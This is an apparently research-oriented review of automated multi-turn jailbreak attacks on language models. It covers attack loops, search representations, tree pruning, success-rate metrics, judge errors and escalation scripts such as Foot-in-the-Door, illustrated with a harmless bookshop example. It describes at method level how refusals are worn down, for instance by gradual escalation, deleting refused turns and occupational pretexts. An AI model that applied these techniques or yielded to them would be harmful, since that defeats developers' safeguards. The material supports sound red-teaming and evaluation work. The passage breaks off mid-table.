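# How automated multi-turn attacks on language models represent their search space, and which failures they can find

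## What does an automated attacker search over in a conversation?

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with malware or harassment. A user can sometimes still get an answer the developer meant to rule out by wording a request oddly or working up to it over several messages. An input that achieves this is called a jailbreak. Early jailbreaks took people considerable ingenuity to write. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a program to generate them instead, and automated attacks have multiplied since.

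Developers attack their own models to find weaknesses before others do, a practice called red teaming. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), this lets companies fix faults before release, but human testers cannot cover the range of situations a large model may meet, which is why there is interest in automating the attacks. Models still have such faults. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks that need no training on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, and the best drew a harmful answer on 6.3% of the goals in a standard test set. The paper's own attacker, trained against the same model, did so on 38.4%.

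Red teaming began as a way to learn what kinds of failure a system has. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers increasingly use it to produce numbers for ranking models and attacks. These purposes call for different tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) points out that a fixed suite supports repeatable comparison. An open-ended search is better at discovering failures, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how common they are.

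A conversation gives an attacker more options than a single message does. In the usual mechanism, which Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *MT-JailBench*, early turns set up an innocent context and draw the model into cooperating. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model may already have accepted part of the framing. The number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn, and no program can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so whoever builds the attacker has to decide which parts of the conversation the program may alter.

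### The attack loop

Every such test has three roles. The target is the model under test. The attacker is the script, program or model that writes the messages to it. The judge is the model or classifier that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it is meant to apply, such as an expert's reading of a company's policy, because a judge can misapply that standard. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply, and a trajectory is the full sequence of turns in a conversation.

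Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods and wrote down a single loop to cover them. A harmless case helps in reading it. Suppose that a publisher's chatbot has instructions never to reveal the culprit in a new detective novel, and a tester wants to know whether a conversation can get the name out of it. The goal, which Li and colleagues write as $T$, is a reply that names the culprit. Each turn $t$ starts with the strategy:

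$$\sigma_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1}, \sigma_{t-1}, \mathcal{S}_{t-1})$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the strategy at turn $t$: a high-level description of how the conversation is to proceed, such as "go through the suspects' alibis one by one", as distinct from its wording. The rule $\mu$ revises it in the light of the record $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ of all conversations so far, the previous strategy $\sigma_{t-1}$, and any notes $\mathcal{S}_{t-1}$ that parallel conversations share. The sign $\sim$ means that the left side is a random draw from the distribution on the right, and the upright bar means "given". Next the attacker writes a message:

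$$q_{k,t} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, \sigma_t, H_{k,t-1}, \mathcal{S}_{t-1})$$

An attacker may run several conversations at once, so $k$ numbers them, and $K_t$ is how many are open at turn $t$. The query policy $\pi$ produces the message $q_{k,t}$ from the goal, the strategy, the history $H_{k,t-1}$ of that one conversation and the shared notes. The target then replies, and the history grows:

$$r_{k,t} \sim \mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_{k,t}, H_{k,t-1}), \qquad H_{k,t} = H_{k,t-1} \cup \{(q_{k,t}, r_{k,t})\}$$

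The letter $\mathcal{V}$, for "victim", is the target. Its reply $r_{k,t}$ depends on the new message and on everything earlier in that conversation. It is also a random draw: chatbots usually sample their words, so the same message at the same point can meet a refusal once and an answer the next time. The turn ends with some bookkeeping and a score:

$$\mathcal{S}_t = \Phi(\mathcal{S}_{t-1}, \mathcal{H}_t), \qquad O_t = \Omega(\mathcal{H}_t), \qquad s_t = \mathcal{J}(O_t, T)$$

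The function $\Phi$ updates the shared notes. $\Omega$ selects the text to judge, $O_t$, which in the simplest case is the latest reply. The judge $\mathcal{J}$ compares $O_t$ with the goal and returns a score $s_t$. The attack succeeds if $s_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ within the maximum number of turns, $N$.

The loop is easy to follow when only one conversation is open ($K_t = 1$), because the shared notes are empty. In the detective case, the attacker might begin by discussing the setting, be refused when it asks about the last chapter, and switch to asking about alibis. A judge with a five-point scale might give 2 for a hint and 5 for the name. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ from 5 to 2 makes a hint count as success, so the same conversation succeeds some turns earlier.

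Attackers differ in how much they use the replies they get. An open-loop attacker chooses all its messages before it sees any reply, drawing the whole list $q_1, \dots, q_N$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid T)$, which depends only on the goal. A closed-loop attacker draws each $q_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1})$, after reading the replies so far. Feng and colleagues call these static and interactive attackers, and they add a type that also decides when to stop.

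### Five choices that define a representation

A search's representation specifies what the attacker can vary, what stays fixed, what it observes, which moves it can make and what counts as success.

An automated attacker may vary a word in one message, a whole message, a complete plan, a set of half-finished conversations, or the numerical weights of a model that writes the messages. The goal nearly always stays fixed, and the target's settings, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), usually do too. Some attackers also keep one strategy throughout and vary only the wording.

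Attackers differ in what they observe during a conversation, from nothing until it ends to the text of each reply and a judge's score for it. In the formulas of Li and colleagues, the next message does not depend on the score. Zhang and colleagues include the score as an input because attacks they rebuilt use it to decide what to do next. In most of this work the attacker has black-box access, meaning it sends text and gets text back. A white-box attacker could also use internal signals such as the target's hidden states.

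An attacker can move to the next turn, retry the current turn with a rewritten message, return to an earlier point and continue from there, restart from an empty conversation, or branch by continuing one history in several ways at once. A script can only move to the next turn. An attacker with more of these moves has more ways to recover from a refusal, but it may send more messages in doing so.

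Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the judge, the threshold, and which replies are judged. Li and colleagues accept a success at any turn, while Feng and colleagues base their main score on only the last reply. These two rules can give very different success rates. Feng and colleagues ran GOAT, an attack in which a language model draws on a set list of tactics, against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. GOAT succeeded on 5.0% of goals when only the last reply counted, and on 66.7% when a success at any of the first ten turns counted. Presumably, many conversations included a harmful answer partway through but ended with a milder one.

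The table gives typical settings for five kinds of attacker. Pruning, in the last row, means dropping some partial conversations so that the search can extend others.

| Attacker | Varies | Holds fixed | Observes | Moves | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Only the goal that fills its slots | Order, number and phrasing of messages | Nothing until the end | Advance | Judge accepts the last reply |
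| Plan | The full list of messages, before turn one | That list, once the conversation opens | Nothing until the end | Advance; restart with a new plan | Judge accepts the last reply |
| Closed-loop attacker | The next message | Goal, turn limit, often the strategy | Replies, often scores | Advance, retry, go back, restart | Score reaches the threshold at some turn |
| Trained attacker | Its own weights in training, then its messages | Reward, practice goals, practice target | Rewards in training; replies in use, if closed-loop | Many sampled trajectories in training; advance or stop in use | High reward in training; judge's verdict in use |
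| Dialogue tree | A set of partial conversations | Goal, limits on width and depth | Replies and scores on every branch | Branch, advance, prune | Score reaches the threshold on any branch |

Published attacks do not always fit one row, so a reader can't tell from an attack's name alone what its search could change. Li and colleagues classify Foot-in-the-Door (FITD), which moves from innocuous questions to sensitive ones in small steps, as a fixed template, while Feng and colleagues classify it as an interactive attack. Zhang and colleagues list it as an attack that writes its messages in advance but repairs one when the target refuses, which probably explains the disagreement. ActorAttack, which builds a conversation around people or things related to the goal, can optionally modify its plan in response to replies. Feng and colleagues tested it with that option off, so its plan stayed fixed.

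Li and colleagues instead classify methods by where the harmful intent lies in the attack loop: in the content of the messages, in the revision of the strategy, in the branching of histories, or in a goal split across separate sessions. A method can belong to several classes. Their scheme helps a defender decide how much of the traffic to monitor, whereas the five choices above affect what a tester's search could have reached.

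### Refining one prompt is not a conversation

Some automated attacks run for many rounds but produce only one-turn conversations. Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced a well-known one, PAIR, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the prompt and reply together. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score, then writes a new prompt.

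Only the attacker has access to the earlier rounds in this procedure. Under refinement, each of the target's replies is drawn from $\mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_t, C_0)$, where $C_0$ is whatever precedes the first message, such as a system prompt. In a conversation, each reply is drawn from $\mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$, where $H_{t-1}$ includes the target's own earlier replies. For the target, twenty rounds of refinement are therefore twenty separate one-turn conversations. A tree of candidate prompts differs from a tree of dialogues in the same way.

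Refinement produces a message that works on its own, so another user could paste it into a fresh chat, while a multi-turn search produces a trajectory whose last message may do nothing without the earlier turns. In the detective case, a request to "put those three clues together" works only if the chatbot has already supplied three clues.

If the target refuses at turn four, an attack program can retry by sending a rewritten message with the refusal still in the history, or it can delete the refused turn and continue without it. Any chat user can do the first, but the second requires an interface that allows edits to earlier turns. Li and colleagues count an attack as multi-turn if it uses two or more attacker queries with the target's actual replies, or several coordinated trajectories. They exclude a single prompt that contains an invented dialogue.

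### Success rates, budgets and goal sets

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals for which the judge records a failure. ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal. ASR@$k$ allows $k$ attempts and asks for at least one success:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,k})$$

There are $n$ goals, and $s_{i,j}$ is 1 if the judge accepts attempt $j$ at goal $i$ and 0 if not, so the maximum is 1 if any attempt works. *SEMA* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the SEMA-Auto researchers, treats a single attempt as the strictest setting. Mazeika and colleagues instead compute the share of test cases that elicit one given behaviour. They have the target pick its most likely word at each step, so repeating a test gives the same result.

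When the target samples its words, repeating an attack can make success much more likely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better. They also sent 50 harmful requests, without any attack, to the older model Llama 2-7B. A judge model that followed published scoring instructions counted no failures with one reply per request, but counted failures on half of the requests with 100 replies each. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the judge's 50% should not be read as the share of requests that received useful harmful answers.

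Some goals are harder than others, but the formula applies the same success rate to all of them. Two attacks with an ASR@1 of 10% can therefore have different ASR@10 scores. If every goal has a 10% chance of success per attempt, ASR@10 is 65%. If half the goals have a 20% chance and the rest have none, ASR@10 is only 45%, and further attempts cannot raise the success rate above 50%.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule than "at least one", counting a goal only if all $k$ attempts succeed. At $p = 0.5$ and three attempts, the success rate is 87.5% under the lenient "at least one" rule and 12.5% under the strict one. Testers need the lenient rule to find out whether a failure exists and the strict rule to find out whether an attack works reliably. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year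 survival under another.

An attack's budget covers turns, retries, restarts and target queries as well as attempts. In Li and colleagues' loop, three parallel five-turn conversations use up to fifteen queries in total. The final transcript can show fewer turns than the attack used. Chain of Attack deletes and replaces turns that went badly, so its average of 2.7 turns in Feng and colleagues' tests counts only the turns that remained at the end. Training also uses queries. With the settings Feng and colleagues report for their main runs, the two training stages take about 41,000 practice conversations before the attacker's first scored attempt, and ASR@1 includes none of them. Zhang and colleagues fix budgets and judges across attacks because either can shift the scores. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting the attempt budget and stopping rule for every safety test, along with the prohibited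 behaviours, the attacker's access, the judge's rule for partial compliance, how much the defence impairs harmless use, and the exact version and settings of the model.

The goals mostly come from two public collections. One is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built in 2023. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the target must reproduce exactly, and a set of harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, where the attack succeeds if the target makes any reasonable attempt to comply. The multi-turn studies use the behaviours. Zou and colleagues report 500 of them, but Feng and colleagues count 520 in the released file. Feng and colleagues trained their attacker on 416 of these and by default report scores on all 520, so their AdvBench results include goals the attacker was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues use a subset of 50, chosen to avoid near-duplicates.

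HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, is broader. Its 510 behaviours comprise 200 standard text requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 requests with a passage of context and 110 with an image. Its designers drew on the usage policies of four AI companies and split the behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing. Multi-turn studies tend to use much less of it. Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use the 159 standard requests in the test portion, so a "HarmBench score" in this literature usually leaves out copyright, context and images. The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. With 159 goals, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and with 50 goals the margin is about 14.

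In both collections, each goal counts once. An attacker that finds one conversation leading to a harmful answer gets the same credit as one that finds ten very different conversations, so ASR measures how many goals have at least one known route to failure, but not how many routes there are.

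## How can the choice of representation stop a search from finding a failure?

If an attack scores zero on a goal, there may be no conversation that makes the model fail, or the search may have missed one. A search can miss a failing conversation for three reasons. Its representation may be unable to express the conversation, so no run could produce it. The representation may be able to express it, but the search may be unlikely to reach it within the budget. Or the search may reach it, but the judge does not recognise the failure. The score is zero in all three cases, and a larger budget directly addresses only the second.

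In a made-up example, a bookshop's assistant has instructions not to reveal how a certain novel ends. On each of five turns, a tester sends one of four fixed messages: a question about the plot (P), a question about a character (C), a question about the author (A) or a request for similar books (S). There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible sequences. Suppose that exactly one of them, S-A-C-P-C, gets the assistant to reveal the ending, on the last turn. This example only illustrates what can happen to a search. Real models accept any wording and may have many failing conversations for a goal, or none.

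Three scripts cover three of the 1,024 sequences. If S-A-C-P-C is not one of them, the tester can run the scripts a thousand times without finding the failure. An attacker that can pick any of the four kinds at every turn can produce the sequence, but if it tries 100 different sequences at random, its chance of including the right one is just under 10%. Even then, the assistant may reveal the ending indirectly, by comparing the heroine to "another narrator who turns out to be the thief". A judge that looks for a plain statement of the ending would miss this.

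A representation can express only the attacks that can be built from the moves someone gave it. Even a search through all 1,024 sequences of four kinds of message would miss a failure that needs a fifth kind, such as a question in French.

### Telling the causes apart

To find out why a search missed a failure, a tester needs an example of that failure from a human tester or a different attack. The tester first replays the conversation to confirm that the target still fails. If the attacker's rules don't allow the conversation's messages, order or length, the representation excluded the failure. If they do, the tester can start the attacker partway through, say after turn three, and see whether it reaches the failure. If it succeeds from there but not from the beginning, the difficulty was in reaching that point. The judge needs a separate check, in which the tester gives it only the finished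 transcript.

When no failure is known, the tester can raise the search budget. If new failures appear, the attacker could already produce some of the conversations it missed, but hadn't done so within the smaller budget. If none appear, the tester can't tell whether the attacker can never produce a failing conversation or does so too rarely to observe, such as once in a million runs.

Machine translation offers a precedent. A translation system gives every possible translation a probability, and a fast method called beam search looks for the most probable one while keeping only a few partial translations at a time. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) compared beam search with a slower, exact search that always finds the most probable translation. Beam search missed that translation for more than half of the sentences. The exact search also showed that the most probable translation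 was often empty, a fault in the system's probabilities that beam search had hidden because it missed those translations. Nobody can search all free-text conversations exactly, but a stronger search may similarly expose the judge's faults along with the target's.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that sample many replies to each prompt, reports a success rate per reply of 4.4% under one judge and 0.3% under a stricter judge on the same replies. An audit of the 20 hardest prompts found that almost all the successes recorded by the more lenient judge were false. A tester who makes many attempts at a difficult goal may therefore record the judge's errors as successes.

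Judges also miss attacks that succeeded. The usual measure is recall, the share of successful attacks that a judge identifies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports it beside the false-positive rate, because false positives inflate the ASR. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), red-teaming specialists labelled 600 attempts by hand. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the attempts they counted as jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, although the labellers were not experts in those subjects. If the overall rates held elsewhere, the judge would undercount successes when the true success rate was above about 9% and overcount them below that.

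The choice of judge can matter more than most differences between attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five judge models rated the same 6,840 attempts. Four judges rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of the attempts harmful, and the fifth rated 20.0% harmful. The study counts an attempt as a jailbreak only when at least four judges rate it harmful. This rule removes doubtful successes, but it can't recover a failure that an earlier judge filtered out.

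A judge's errors also depend on the representation. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks built on strings of nonsense characters may draw more incoherent replies from the target, and that common judges sometimes mistake such replies for successes. The same judge could then give two attackers different scores even if they found the same failures.

### Fixed messages against messages that depend on the reply

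Suppose the bookshop assistant is deterministic, so the same message after the same history always gets the same reply. A closed-loop attacker eventually completes S-A-C-P-C. The tester then sends those five messages as a fixed list in a new conversation. The first message gets the same reply as before because the starting point is the same. The second message therefore follows the same history and also gets the same reply, and so on to the end. Bertsekas (2019) states in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* that, in any deterministic system, the starting state and the list of actions determine every later state.

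An open-loop attacker that can write any list of messages can reproduce any transcript that a closed-loop attacker finds. The two differ only in how much searching they need to find the right list.

The number of queries needed can still determine whether a search finds the failure. Suppose the assistant's tone grew warmer whenever a message was on the failing path, and the tester could take back a message that was not. A closed-loop attacker would need at most 20 queries, four at each of five turns. An open-loop attacker that learned only whether a whole list of messages had worked might have to try all 1,024 conversations. With a budget of 100 queries, the closed-loop attacker would be certain to find the failure, while the open-loop attacker would probably miss it.

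Real chatbots are not deterministic. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no attack added, to four small open models. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, the response label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) still changed across five runs for 5% to 12% of the requests. Some of those changes came from the judge. At temperature 1, where the model samples its words freely, the range was 12% to 24%. These requests were single messages, whereas in a conversation, a different reply early on also changes the history for every later message.

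The bookshop can be made random too. After each of the first four messages, the assistant's reply now dwells either on the plot or on a character, with equal chances. It reveals the ending on turn five only if each following message matched the reply before it, P after plot and C after character. The opening message can be anything. A fixed list such as S-P-C-C-P has to guess four replies correctly, so it works with probability

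$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

A closed-loop attacker that knows the rule succeeds every time. Without the rule, an attacker that sees every reply but picks among the four kinds at random succeeds only once in 256 attempts.

Repeating the fixed list helps to some extent. Ten attempts give a 48% chance of at least one success, and 47 attempts give a 95% chance. An open-loop test with enough attempts would therefore probably find the failure, but it would badly understate how reliably an attentive user could cause it. A fixed list might produce any individual transcript, but it cannot express the instruction to match the last reply. The chance of success per attempt also shrinks as the number of replies to match grows, falling to 1 in 1,024 with ten replies.

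*SEMA*, whose attacker writes all its messages in advance, argues however that a fixed list shrinks the search, because the attacker explores only messages instead of every combination of messages and replies. In the random bookshop, there are 1,024 lists of five messages, but 16,384 combinations of those messages with the first four replies. A fixed list can also include messages that suit whatever came before, such as "go on with that", which the four kinds of message in the example leave out.

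Results from trained attackers suggest that real cases fall well short of the example's sixteen to one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared its closed-loop attacker with SEMA's open-loop one, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the target. Both attackers were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The closed-loop attacker scored higher on HarmBench (91.0% versus 84.5%) and slightly lower on AdvBench (90.0% versus 92.5%). However, it had also trained against GPT-4.1 itself, whereas SEMA's attackers trained against small Llama models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading replies.

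### Branching and pruning

To see what a tree search adds, return to the deterministic bookshop, where only S-A-C-P-C fails. The full tree sends four messages on turn one, then four more from each conversation so far:

$$4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}364 \text{ queries.}$$

That is guaranteed to produce the failure. It also takes far fewer than the 5,120 queries needed to run 1,024 separate conversations, because conversations with the same opening share the queries for it.

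Most real trees are far too large to complete, so the program prunes them. If it keeps four conversations after each turn, the first turn takes four queries and the program keeps all four conversations. Each of the four later turns takes 16 queries, so the total is $4 + 4 \times 16 = 68$ queries, about 5% of the full tree.

If the program chooses at random which four to keep, the failing path has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving each pruning, after turns two, three and four. No pruning is needed after turn five, when the judge evaluates all 16 finished conversations. The path therefore survives with probability $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$. This equals the chance of finding it among 16 complete conversations drawn at random from the 1,024, so random pruning reduces the number of queries but does not direct the search toward the failure. Repeating the pruned search with new random choices raises the chance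 slowly. Reaching about an even chance takes 44 runs and 2,992 queries, more than twice as many as the full tree requires.

The program could instead keep only the four conversations per turn in which the assistant has so far disclosed the most about the story. If the failing path showed such disclosure at every turn, this rule would find it with 68 queries instead of 1,364. But S-A-C-P-C opens with a request for similar books and a question about the author. After turn two, it ranks below conversations in which the assistant is already discussing the plot, so the program drops it. Because the target is deterministic, further runs build the same tree and cannot expose the miss. The tester has to keep more conversations per turn or rank them differently.

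The tree search in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) drops malformed and off-topic branches, then removes some of the rest at random, so it does not rank branches by how much the target model complies early on.

A judge's mistake can have the same effect as a bad ranking rule. If the judge's score decides which conversations continue and it scores a reply too low on turn two, the search loses everything that would have followed. An auditor could not find the missed failure in the final results, because the search stopped before producing it.

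### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Several papers describe multi-turn attacks as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making choices in sequence. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, set it out most explicitly. The state is the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$ in the notation of the attack loop. The action is the attacker's next message, $q_t$. The transition is the target's reply, drawn from $\mathcal{V}(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$, which adds a turn to the history and so creates the next state. The reward $R_t$ scores the turn for harm. The attacker tries to make the expected total as large as possible:

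$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds here because the state contains the whole history.

A closed-loop attacker follows a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. An open-loop attacker has only a list of actions, one per turn. In the deterministic bookshop, there are $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341$ states in which the tester must choose a message. Each has four possible actions, so the full tree takes 1,364 queries. With two possible replies to each message, there are 4,681 such states.

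Each part of the model is also a place where a designer can rule out a failure, often without meaning to.

The transition is the clearest example. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) studies attempts to talk models out of correct facts. As in PAIR, the target receives each message with no memory of earlier ones, which suits a study of persuasion that has to work in a single message. With this transition, a search in the bookshop example could never build up S-A-C-P-C, however large its budget.

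Methods differ in what they include in the attacker's state. Guo and colleagues include the goal and the attacker's private reasoning, neither of which the target sees. *MTSA* (2025) defines two states, one for the attacker, which includes the goal, and one for the target, which does not. If the attacker's state left out older turns, the attacker could not follow any rule that depends on them.

An action can be more than a message. In *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (2025), the attacker selects a tactic and writes a message to carry it out. Belaire and colleagues split the choice between two models, one that sets the style of the next message and one that writes it word by word. In one version the first model picks from ten templates, eight of them personas, and in another it writes its own guidance. Failures that depend on a style outside the ten are harder, and perhaps impossible,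 for the template version to reach.

Rewards determine which unfinished conversations look promising. Guo and colleagues give a whole conversation a reward of 1 if any reply crosses a harm threshold and 0 otherwise. Belaire and colleagues score every turn by subtracting the harmfulness of the attacker's message from that of the reply, which favours innocent-looking messages that draw harmful replies. If revealing the ending is the harm, S-A-C-P-C gets no reward for its first four turns under either measure.

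Ideally, a tester would judge a partial conversation by its value, the reward still to come if every later choice is the best one. Bertsekas shows how to calculate this backwards from the end. In the deterministic bookshop, with a reward of 1 for the ending and no discount, S-A has a value of 1 although it has earned nothing yet, and P-P has a value of 0 however talkative the assistant has become. A program that pruned by true value would never discard the path to the failure, but calculating those values requires the full set of outcomes, and therefore the 1,364 queries that pruning was supposed to save. Practical searches use a substitute instead. Early compliance is one, but it wrongly ranks P-P above S-A. Belaire and colleagues train a model to estimate long-term value from the conversation so far. In principle, this model could assign a high value to an opening that draws little early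 compliance, but only if training has included enough conversations that begin that way and end in failure.

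## What can a fixed escalation script find?

A program that follows a script can change only the words that fill the script's slots, so it has almost nothing to search. Most scripts for multi-turn attacks escalate by opening with a question that any chatbot would answer and moving closer to the real request at every turn.

The idea comes from social psychology. In a study by Freedman and Fraser (1966), people who had displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces FITD, an attack on language models based on this effect and named after it. A high success rate would show that escalation works on models, but not that it works for the same reason as on people.

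FITD is close to a fixed script, but it adapts when the target refuses a message, whereas a true script sends the next message regardless of the reply. A helper model writes a series of messages, twelve in the main tests, that escalates from innocuous to the goal, and the program sends them in order. When the target refuses one, the program deletes it from the conversation. It then either prompts the target to bring its last answer closer to what the previous message requested, or inserts a message that falls between the last one the target accepted and the one it refused.

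### Two templates and 1,500 topics

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested a script in this strict sense. A harmless version for the bookshop assistant might have two slots, NOVEL and OCCUPATION. The first message asks what genre NOVEL belongs to, the second who its main characters are, and the third how reviewers received it. In the fourth, the user claims an OCCUPATION and a professional interest in the plot. The fifth asks how NOVEL ends and repeats the reason for asking. A hundred novels then give a hundred conversations, all with the same shape. In symbols,

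$$q_t = f_t(x), \qquad t = 1,\dots,5,$$

where $x$ stands for the words that fill the slots and $f_t$ is the template for turn $t$. No reply appears on the right-hand side, so this is an open-loop attacker.

For the actual test, GPT-5 listed 100 categories of illegal activity, ten topics within each, and an occupation that might plausibly involve researching them. A template like the one above turned these into 1,000 conversations. Another template covered 500 offensive viewpoints. It opens with a question about the viewpoint, continues with three short expressions of confusion that have no slots, and ends by asking for a first-person article defending the viewpoint. Expressions of confusion suit almost any reply, so the conversation can stay coherent even though the messages don't depend on the model's answers.

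The set covers 1,175 distinct topics by the researchers' count, but it contains only two conversation patterns. Kumarappan and Mujoo found both through a preliminary search by hand, in which they tried several pretexts and styles and kept those that worked most consistently across models. They noticed that more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals. When reporting success rates, they don't count this search as part of the attack's budget.

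The researchers sent all five messages to seven models, then sent the last message alone in a fresh conversation. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the last reply counted as a jailbreak.

| Target | Illegal activities, five turns | Illegal activities, last message only | Offensive content, five turns | Offensive content, last message only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 27.4 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
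| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5 | 0.7 | 97.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 11.8 | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For illegal activities, the earlier turns made a large difference on some OpenAI models. GPT-4o Mini almost never complied when it received only the last message, but it complied in a third of cases when the four earlier messages came first. For offensive content, the last message alone mostly worked on the OpenAI models, and the earlier turns lowered the success rate on two of them.

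The last message still contains the pretext when it is sent alone, so the comparison measures what the four earlier turns add to a carefully worded request. It does not include a rate for a plain request.

The offensive-content figures also depend on a lenient judge. It was told to accept any reply containing quotation marks or double asterisks, which mark bold text, as the requested article, and to accept any elaboration, so a refusal with a bold heading could pass. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that the formatting rule might inflate the rates, but saw no material effect on the trends when they reviewed replies by hand. They report 98% agreement between the judge and human reviewers. The six errors they list imply a sample of about 300 of the experiment's 21,000 replies, and roughly 34 replies in that sample were jailbreaks.

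Kumarappan and Mujoo describe Gemini 2.5 Flash as nearly immune to these attacks. In some cases, a safety filter blocked the conversation before the model wrote anything, so the result applies to the whole service, not just the model. It also covers only two templates, and other experiments suggest that a different script can give a very different result.

### Escalation, order and pace

Compared with a direct request, an escalating script sends more messages, gives the target more context and raises the sensitivity step by step. Li and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which of these differences matter.

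The experiment used 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests. A direct attacker made each request once. A persistent attacker rephrased it after every refusal, up to ten times. The third attacker, FITD, escalated over at most ten turns. On Llama-3.3-70B, the direct attacker succeeded on 5% of goals, the persistent one on 9% and FITD on 44%. In the same order, the rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, 43%, 45% and 82% on DeepSeek-V3, and 34%, 37% and 96% on Llama-3. The persistent attacker's success rate was 2 to 6 percentage points higher than the direct attacker's, while FITD's was at least 35 points higher than the persistent attacker's.

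Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how FITD organises a conversation. But FITD also deletes refused messages and inserts easier ones, whereas the persistent attacker presumably left refusals in the conversation and carried on. Some of FITD's advantage may therefore come from reacting to the model's replies, which a fixed script can't do.

The next experiment is closer to a true script because it uses MRCJ, a method that sets its schedule in advance and draws questions from a bank graded by sensitivity. Li and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and changed only the sequence of sensitivity levels, which rose, stayed low throughout, or came in random order. The final requests were 50 goals from AdvBench, so each is worth two percentage points.

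| Target | Rising | Low throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising order did at least as well as both alternatives on every target, but it only tied with staying at low levels on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. It led each alternative by at most three goals on Qwen2, and led both by a wide margin only on Llama-3. Which alternative did worse also depended on the target. Random order severely reduced success on the Vicuna models, where staying at low levels made no difference. On Gemma, staying at low levels reduced success by 24 points and random order by only 6. A rising script is a sensible default, but these results don't show that escalation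 is generally what makes attacks succeed.

The third experiment kept the levels in rising order and varied how quickly they rose. Every schedule had four rounds, started with a rise of one level and finished four levels above the starting point. There are ten ways to distribute the remaining three levels over the last three rounds. Li and colleagues tested seven of them, nearly all the schedules this small representation allows, and left out the three that make the whole remaining rise in a single jump.

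Each round has its own reported success rate. This rate sometimes falls from one round to the next, so it must measure only that round's reply and not count successes in earlier rounds. In the table, "1, 1, 2, 4" means the script rose one level, stayed there, rose one more, and then rose two.

| Level in each round | Llama-3, last round | Qwen2, last round | Qwen2, best round | Average of seven targets, last round |
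|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 68% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
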